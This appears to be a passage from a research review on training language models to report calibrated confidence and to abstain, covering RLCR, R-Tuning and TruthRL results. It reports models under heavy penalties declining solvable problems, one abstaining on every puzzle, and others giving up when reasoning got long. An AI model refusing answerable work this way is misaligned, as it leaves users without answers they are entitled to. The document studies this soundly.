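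Differences between released models also suggest that leaderboards only partly explain why models guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. In 33.6% of replies, the model assigned an invented species to a group as if it existed. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. All these models came from a field where most leaderboards rewarded guessing, yet some almost never guessed here. Part of the reason may be that an invented species is easier to recognise as unknown than an obscure fact about a real person. GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to 44% of the SimpleQA questions.

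A lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a developer from choosing a more cautious model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and this happened while most of the main tests still counted only right answers. Nobody has tested whether changing the leaderboards would make hallucination rates fall faster. Such a test would require developers to adopt the new scoring and train models with it in mind.

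The poor scores at high stated penalties are the clearest sign that scoring is only part of the problem. When the question states that abstaining earns 75% credit, answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Yet all four leading models gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Either they overestimated their chance of being right or they didn't apply the threshold to their estimate. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only 40% of the time will answer at a 75% threshold even if it follows the rule exactly.

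## Training models to report calibrated confidence

Stating a penalty in the prompt can't help a model that misjudges its chance of being right, but training can target its estimate of that chance directly. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the training target as GPT-3's measured accuracy. Accuracy is a rate over many answers, so this target doesn't show which individual answers are right.

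Damani and colleagues instead use a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states its confidence as a number, and the reward depends on that number and on whether the answer was right.

### The reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy-only tests do. RLCR subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

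- if the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)²;
- if the answer is wrong, the reward is −q².

When an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which peaks at p² when q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.27 if the model states 90% and 0.36 if it states 60%. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.09, compared with 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

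Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared gap alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The same problem can arise with other proper scoring rules. If an answer has probability p of being right, its best expected reward under the logarithmic score is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is between 0 and about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt at a hard question can expect. In a toy task of predicting random draws, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with the squared gap was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the model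 trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse into invalid answers, and its accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the squared gap.

The proof shows what the reward favours, but not what p depends on. If a model can recognise only the topic of a question, the best confidence it can state is its success rate on that topic. A model that gets 60 of 100 answers right and always states 60% receives an average reward of 0.36. It would receive 0.60 if it could state 100% for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones, so the reward encourages the model to use finer signals than the topic.

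### Results on the trained task

The main experiments started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs. The researchers left out one of the two needed paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the text often lacked the information needed to answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence from 0 to 1.

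For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary reward for correctness and measured its confidence in its answers in four ways. They asked the model for a confidence, trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether an answer was right, used a probe on the original model's last layer, and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

The tests used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both needed paragraphs present, and six sets of questions unlike the training data.

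| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only training, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same answers, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Same answers, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
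| Same answers, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error without a detectable loss of accuracy. Comparing it with the confidence stated by the correctness-only model exaggerates its advantage, though, because that model stated close to 100% for nearly every question. Its calibration error of 0.37 is therefore just the share of questions it got wrong. The separate classifier is a stronger baseline, and it came close to RLCR on HotpotQA.

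Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. RLCR's calibration error was still only 0.09 when the model was asked to skip the analysis. The model rewarded only for correctness still had an error of 0.34 when asked to write an analysis, down from 0.37.

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems. RLCR again matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. The separate classifier had the same calibration error as RLCR but was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the model first learned from 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But that version's accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, largely because it put random numbers where the answer belonged. Adding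 a line to the prompt that warned against this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

On HotpotQA, RLCR improved calibration more in some models than in others. Calibration error fell from 0.38 with correctness-only training to 0.09 with RLCR in OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in the newer Qwen3-8B.

### Unfamiliar questions

The average over the six other sets hides large differences between them. These are the results for the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA:

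| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The model's confidence was too high on SimpleQA and too low on CommonsenseQA. With 91% of CommonsenseQA answers right, a calibration error of 0.30 can come mostly from underconfidence. One would expect both mismatches if the model partly carried over its usual success rate from HotpotQA.

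The average calibration error is weak evidence that RLCR's training transferred to other kinds of questions. The RLCR model was right 44.4% of the time on new questions of the kind it trained on, with some paragraphs missing. A model that stated 44% confidence for every question in the six other sets would have an average calibration error of about 0.24, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. The AUROC is better evidence that something transferred, because RLCR averaged 0.68 and a constant confidence would score 0.50. Discrimination also transferred better than calibration when Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on arithmetic.

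Calibration error on a single unfamiliar dataset can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is. The correctness-only model usually reported 100% confidence. Its error was only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because it answered nearly all of those questions correctly, but the same level of confidence led to an error of 0.88 on SimpleQA.

The RLCR model's stated confidences were also less coherent on unfamiliar tasks. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 100%, as they should. On unfamiliar tasks they often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than for the model trained only for correctness.

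*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give a confidence estimate both before and after reasoning. Training on maths improved calibration on GPQA and TriviaQA, but the paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as challenging.

### An existing signal, a new one or typical success rates?

Suppose a trained model gives a date for Adam Kalai's birthday and states 1% confidence. Before training, the model may already have had an internal sign that the date was missing, and training may have taught it to express this. Training may instead have created a way of detecting the gap. Or the model may only have learned that it usually gets the birthdays of little-known people wrong.

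One comparison by Damani and colleagues shows that a calibration reward can teach a model to report little more than its average success rate. They took a model trained only for correctness and applied the reward to its analysis and confidence, but not to its reasoning or answers. The calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, the same as if the model had stated its average accuracy, 62%, as its confidence every time.

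Full RLCR did better, with an AUROC of 0.69, so its confidence varied between questions in a way that helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Some of that variation depended on clues visible in the text. The AUROC was 0.80 on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing, which a careful reader can notice, and 0.69 on questions with every paragraph present. The separate classifier reached 0.66 from the text of the question and solution alone. It started from the same pretrained model, so it had similar knowledge, but it had no access to the answering model's activations.

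The model trained only for correctness stated 100% confidence almost every time, but the token probabilities of its HotpotQA answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the confidence stated by the RLCR-trained model. This is evidence that the token probabilities carried information about correctness without calibration training. On the maths problems, however, they did hardly better than chance.

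Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined the internals of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after training it on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. Its accuracy stayed at about 36%, while its average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40% and its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. In the paper's other evaluations, the error after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133, but the drop was large in each.

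Training lowered the model's stated confidence and also raised the correlation between that confidence and how often the model got the same question right over repeated attempts, from 0.18 to 0.52. Rescaling the untrained model's stated confidence with a temperature adjustment was much less effective. It left the calibration error at 0.185 on the set where training brought it down to 0.036. Rescaling can't change which answers get higher confidence, so training must have changed that ranking too.

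Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a weak confidence signal that the model already had. They base this mainly on three observations:

- Before training, the activations at the point where the model writes its confidence favoured high numbers in the final layers, for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they favoured low numbers for many of the wrong ones.
- Training strongly changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but barely changed those of the individual words in the reasoning.
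- At the confidence digits, the overall geometry of the activations stayed almost the same in every layer.

The researchers also trained a model to insert a warning marker in its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. Its weights changed by a similar amount to those of the model trained to report confidence, but its activations in the later layers moved steadily away from the original model's. Lighter training therefore doesn't explain why the confidence-trained model's geometry stayed stable.

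These observations are what we would expect if the model learned to report an existing signal, but also if it learned typical success rates for different kinds of questions. A pretrained model already represents what a question is about, so learning to state a low number for obscure birthdays wouldn't require new geometry either. The measure of geometry compares all the dimensions of the activations together, so it could miss a small new direction. Guo and colleagues also argue mathematically that training only makes existing responses more or less likely. But a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so this would be true even of an ability that the model lacked in practice.

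A probe trained on the original model's activations just before it answered gives more direct evidence. The probe flagged 70% of answers as probably wrong, and 89% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers. The original model's activations therefore contained information about its errors, though the probe may have detected the kind of question rather than what the model knew.

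Training can also move a signal without any reward for calibration. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B in three ways on the same maths problems:

- fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model;
- reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers;
- distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's token probabilities.

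They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, not by asking the model. They tested whether this confidence, measured just before the reasoning began, predicted which problems the model would solve. After the model had written many solutions, they compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the 10% of solutions in which it was most confident.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
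|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distilled | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident before problems it went on to fail than before those it solved. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, which is still informative because reversing the ranking would give 0.680. The same model's confidence over its completed solutions was the only confidence measure that clearly improved the vote. The distilled model's confidence was useful early in its reasoning, but later its wrong solutions could look more confident than its right ones. A researcher who measured confidence at only one point might therefore conclude that training had created or destroyed a signal when it had only changed the point at which the signal appeared.

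A model's stated confidence can change independently of these probabilities. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on long reasoning made models express more hesitation without lowering their internal confidence. Distillation made a model sound more certain while its token-level confidence fell.

Calibration training most likely teaches a model to express signals that were already present in its activations or written reasoning, on a scale set partly by its success rate during training. The results can be explained without assuming that training creates a new signal, though they don't rule that out.

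To test whether calibration training creates a new signal of correctness or teaches the model to use an existing one, researchers could train probes to predict correctness at many points in the model, before and after calibration training. If the best probe on the original model predicts correctness as well as the trained model's stated confidence does, calibration training probably taught the model to use an existing signal. If the stated confidence and the probes on the trained model clearly outperform every probe on the original model, it probably created a new one.

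Researchers could test whether a model bases its stated confidence on typical success rates for similar questions or on its own knowledge. After calibration training, they could teach the model the birthdays of half the people on a list of people it doesn't know about. Questions about the two halves would look alike, so a model that relied on success rates would state similar confidence for both, while one that relied on its own knowledge would state higher confidence for the half it had learned. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report such a test.

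Kumaran found that without calibration training, the confidence models state often reflects their commitment to an answer more than its correctness. Whatever the source of the signal, a calibration reward ties stated confidence to the grader's verdict, which can differ from the truth. For example, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence when asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The answer key has "Lithuanian-born French", and the grading required an exact match. Under such grading, a model's confidence has to account for the chance that a reasonable answer won't match the key.

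### The false answer remains

Damani and colleagues asked their models who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and wrote in its analysis that he is not a well-known figure in oceanography. Both answers were wrong, since the recipient was Annick Bricaud, but the RLCR model's lower confidence was more appropriate.

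RLCR's reward gives the model no reason to withhold an answer it is unsure of. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that probability as its confidence, it earns p² on average, which is more than zero whenever the answer has any chance of being right. "I don't know" counts as incorrect, so it earns at most zero. RLCR didn't reduce errors on obscure facts. The model got 12.1% of SimpleQA right, compared with 12.4% after correctness-only training.

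Whether the name Schiedek still counts as a confabulation depends on whether the reader sees the model's stated confidence. If someone copies only the name into a report, its readers won't see the warning. Stated confidence prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it, for example by withholding answers below some threshold. Such thresholds work less well on unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was overconfident overall, and its confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, so a threshold chosen on HotpotQA would let through many false answers.

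Guo and colleagues had a model search for evidence and answer again when its confidence was low. Their trained model searched on 48.1% of questions and got 41.6% of all answers right, compared with 28.4% for a system that searched every time. Part of the difference may come from the trained model giving better answers rather than from its choice of when to search.

Some wrong answers also keep high confidence after training. In Guo and colleagues' breakdown of wrong answers, the share with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A further 31.0% still had confidence between 50% and 70%, although another summary in the paper gives only 3.5% for everything above 50%. In one of the remaining high-confidence errors, the trained model had to decide whether two films came from the same country. Both were French, but it placed one in Belgium, reasoned correctly from there, and answered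 "No" with 90% confidence.

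## Training models to say "I don't know"

RLCR trains a model to report low confidence in a doubtful answer, but the model still gives the answer. Developers can also train a model to withhold doubtful answers, either by fine-tuning it on examples of admitting ignorance or by reinforcement learning with a separate reward for abstaining. Ideally, such a model would abstain when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday but still give 14 March for Einstein's.

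### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built their training examples from a model's own successes and failures:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the answer key. Questions it got right form a "certain" set, and the rest form an "uncertain" set.
3. To each question they add the correct answer, a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and a reply. The reply is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.
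4. They fine-tune the model on these examples.

R-Tuning made three early models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, decline questions much more often. On FalseQA, whose questions contradict common sense, LLaMA-7B declined 96.6% of questions after R-Tuning, compared with 18.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that declined everything would score 100% on this test. For answerable questions, the measure was average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are right. On factual questions about subjects outside the training set, R-Tuning raised average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 in LLaMA-13B but lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 in LLaMA-7B.

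*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used R-Tuning to train models that also read retrieved documents, choosing the method because it was widely adopted.

As with P(IK), the labels count lucky guesses as knowledge. They also describe the model before training, so they become outdated if it learns the answer to a question labeled "unsure" or forgets the answer to one labeled "sure". The version that keeps the correct answers makes this problem more likely, because it teaches the model those answers while training it to say it is unsure of them.

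Teaching a model new answers can also increase confabulation, as Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found when they fine-tuned a model on facts it didn't know. One explanation is that the model learns to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report results in *TruthRL* that fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers without checking which ones it already knew. Its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% across four sets of factual questions, and it stopped abstaining.

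New facts may not be the only cause of the rise in wrong answers. Right answers also fell, from 32.1% to 24.8%, and in a separate test the same kind of fine-tuning cut accuracy on school maths from 83.0% to 16.3%. The model had probably learned to answer without working through the problem. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on reasoning it had written itself, wrong answers rose only to 56.8%. This training avoided teaching the model new answers, but it also kept the model reasoning before it answered, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

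### TruthRL: a reward with three outcomes

TruthRL has no example answers for the model to copy. The model learns from rewards for its own responses:

1. It writes several responses to the same question.
2. A grader marks each one as right, wrong or abstaining.
3. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the response's advantage.
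5. It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the advantages for three possible groups of four responses, both under these rewards and under a two-outcome reward that gives −1 for abstaining as well as for a wrong answer.

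| Group | Advantages with three outcomes | Advantages with two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 2 abstaining | wrong −1, abstaining +1 | all 0 |
| 1 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining | right +1.41, wrong −1.41, abstaining 0 | right +1.73, wrong and abstaining −0.58 |
| 3 right, 1 abstaining | right +0.58, abstaining −1.73 | right +0.58, abstaining −1.73 |

Both rewards discourage abstaining equally when the model can usually answer, but only the three-outcome reward encourages it to abstain when it can't.

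The responses always come from the current model, so this signal changes as the model learns. Wei and colleagues also tried adding fixed labels. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. On those questions, abstaining earned 1 and any other response earned −1, even a right answer. The average score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels being fixed. That is plausible, but the drop is small, and they didn't test labels updated during training.

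They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives averages over all four sets when the models had no documents to consult. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
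| None beyond the released model | 32.1% / 53.1% / 14.8% | 22.7% / 61.4% / 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% / 75.2% / 0% | 21.3% / 78.7% / 0% |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" as the label | 19.9% / 33.5% / 46.6% | 9.8% / 11.3% / 78.9% |
| Two-outcome reward | 36.7% / 63.3% / 0% | 28.6% / 70.6% / 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% / 20.5% / 48.5% | 18.6% / 12.9% / 68.5% |

TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its share of right answers by about one percentage point. The same kind of training without abstention, using the two-outcome reward, produced a share of right answers 5.7 points higher than TruthRL's.

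When the prompt included search results, Llama's right answers on CRAG even rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, while wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Abstention can't produce new right answers, so the model must also have learned from the training to use the documents better. It learned this with the two-outcome reward too, and its right answers reached 60.3%.

A higher reward for abstaining makes the model abstain more often. In the same setting, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. Wei and colleagues recommend 0 because it gave the best score, but that score, like a reward of 0, gives no credit for abstaining. If abstaining were worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would have scored higher than the one trained with 0, 51.6 to 49.2.

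### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers commonly use two-outcome rewards to train models to reason about maths and programming. If these rewards discourage abstention in general, reasoning models should be worse at abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) cites several studies that found this, including AbstentionBench (2025), a Meta benchmark subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". Some questions are unanswerable because they lack necessary information. A model that fails to notice this has misread the question, which is a different failure from misjudging whether it knows Kalai's birthday, though the same reward could encourage both.

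Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models an "I don't know" option and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 20.8% of the time when the penalty was 100 points, compared with 4.9% when the prompt stated no penalty. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did no better.

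In one case DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a maths problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response given the penalty, but then gave a wrong number anyway.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they differ in many ways besides reasoning training. Wei and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of the reward's effect, because both versions started from the same model. The two-outcome reward ended Llama's abstentions, while the three-outcome reward more than tripled them.

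### Better self-knowledge or general reluctance?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After training, it gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. It makes half as many errors but also gives ten fewer right answers. The last two rows of the table show what the original model could have achieved by withholding 30 answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among attempted questions |
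|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| After training | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% |
| Before training, 30 random answers withheld | 42 | 28 | 30 | 60% |
| Before training, 30 least confident answers withheld | 48 | 22 | 30 | 69% |

If training had only made the model more reluctant to answer, the result would look like the third row, with fewer errors but the same accuracy on attempted questions. The trained model was more accurate on the questions it attempted, so it declined questions selectively. But the original model could have come close by using its existing confidence to decide which questions to decline. With the same number of questions answered, training removed only two more errors than this method would have.

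Accuracy on attempted questions can mislead when comparing policies that answer different shares of the questions. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions when allowed to say "I don't know", and 78% of those answers were right. When its least confident answers were withheld instead, 56% of questions were answered, with 68% accuracy. The second policy was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, despite its lower accuracy. It withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, while the first withheld 88% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones.

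Asking for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, can also show whether training damaged the model's knowledge. If the trained model in the example guessed ten of its 30 declined questions correctly, its total would be 60 correct answers, the same as before training. If it guessed only two correctly, its total would be 52, eight fewer than before.

With Llama, R-Tuning and TruthRL attempted almost the same share of questions, 53% and 52%, but TruthRL was clearly better, giving wrong answers to 20.5% of all questions compared with R-Tuning's 33.5%. TruthRL's accuracy among attempted questions was 60%, whereas R-Tuning's was 37%, no higher than the untrained model's 38%. R-Tuning's abstentions may not have been random, because fine-tuning also made Llama's answers worse, and any benefit from choosing which questions to decline only offset that loss.

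Wei and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over the untrained Llama's responses reduced its errors and increased its abstentions, so part of TruthRL's benefit may have been available without training. They don't report how TruthRL compares with the untrained model when the untrained model answers the same share of questions, keeping only its most confident answers.

### Higher penalties

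Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers in a method they call reinforced hesitation. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each value of λ on hard competition maths problems, then tested each copy 16 times on each of 2,538 others.

| λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among attempted questions |
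|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 avoided about five wrong answers per 100 problems and lost only about one right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 avoided only 2.5 more wrong answers and lost 19 right ones, or nearly eight for each error avoided. That trade is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but few users would want it for homework. The grading also overstates the number of errors, because between 10% and 21% of the answers counted as wrong, depending on λ, differed from the key only in notation.

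The researchers compared these copies with a model trained with RLCR, which answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold for each penalty. At λ = 10, RLCR got 42.7% of problems right and 2.6% wrong, while reinforced hesitation got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. RLCR's results were nearly identical at thresholds of 67% and 83%, so it apparently stated few confidences between them, and this coarse scale may partly explain why it did worse. RLCR's advantage is that the same model can be used for every penalty.

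A penalty can also be too high. On logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, a copy of Qwen3-1.7B trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining every time. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, abstaining is the quickest way to a better score. Once every response in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The copy trained with λ = 10 came close to the same result, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles before the rate fell to about 10%. An average over all the puzzles could hide such a high abstention rate on the easy ones, so abstention rates need to be checked by difficulty.

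Even after recovering, the λ = 10 copy declined puzzles it could have solved. It declined one puzzle 72% of the time, though the copy trained without a penalty solved it on every attempt, and it always declined two others that the unpenalised copy usually solved. Asking the λ = 1 copy again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times in all, raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of its abstentions therefore came from one failed line of reasoning rather than an inability to solve the puzzle.

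The models' explanations fit this. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, the models cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". The models had instructions to abstain if they couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens, and the penalty for running over the limit was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer. Some of the models' apparent knowledge of their limits may have been a learned habit of giving up when the reasoning got long.

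### One model for every penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical for a chatbot that answers questions about both film titles and drug doses. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on maths, stating λ in each prompt and drawing it at random from the five values in the table. The model abstained more often as λ rose, but its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest values, compared with 34 points across the separate copies. It behaved much like a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, so it had mostly learned the strategy that works best for a model that ignores the stated value.

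Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had less success with a wider range of thresholds. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, drew a threshold t between 0 and 1 for each, and penalised a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). The model's abstentions didn't follow t, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers weren't penalised. The penalty grows so quickly as t approaches 1 that its average over the range is infinite. A model that didn't adjust to t would therefore do best by abstaining at the slightest doubt, which may explain the excess abstentions.

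They then trained the model to always answer and state its confidence, using a reward much like RLCR's, and had a program compare that confidence with t. This worked much better. On 100 very hard maths problems, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 and its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 0.79 and 36.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Moon estimated that chance for each of 2,276 trivia questions, then fine-tuned the model on examples of answering or abstaining at a threshold of 50% or 90%. On new questions, the model answered 31% of the time at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

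The learned abstention was still fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the model trained on two thresholds answered about 1% of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", the same model answered 93% to 94%. Adding the line had almost the same effect on the model trained on four thresholds. The line contains no information about the questions, so abstention had come to depend on the form of the prompt, which a test with only one prompt would not have shown.

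### New topics

R-Tuning did worst when the model was tested on a different subject from its training. After training on CRAG's factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's school maths problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. It got only 6.4% wrong, so judging by error rate alone would have made the training look successful. TruthRL transferred far better, with its model getting 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong, and abstaining on 2.7%.

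Wu and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from maths to SimpleQA's obscure facts. Their model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so its confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. They conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. But the model was still far too confident. It knew only 5.8% of the answers, so abstaining on every question would have been the right decision 94% of the time. The 50% confidence threshold that suited maths was much too lenient here. With it, the model made the right decision 54% of the time, which means it gave wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

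Even when the training transfers, a model may be judging how hard questions are for models in general rather than consulting its own knowledge. Moon tested this by training OLMo 3 on labels showing which questions another model could answer. This version was about as good at choosing which questions to answer as one trained on labels from OLMo 3 itself, so Moon concludes that OLMo 3 learned to judge difficulty rather than its own knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked slightly better than another model's, but that result comes from a single training run on 500 questions.
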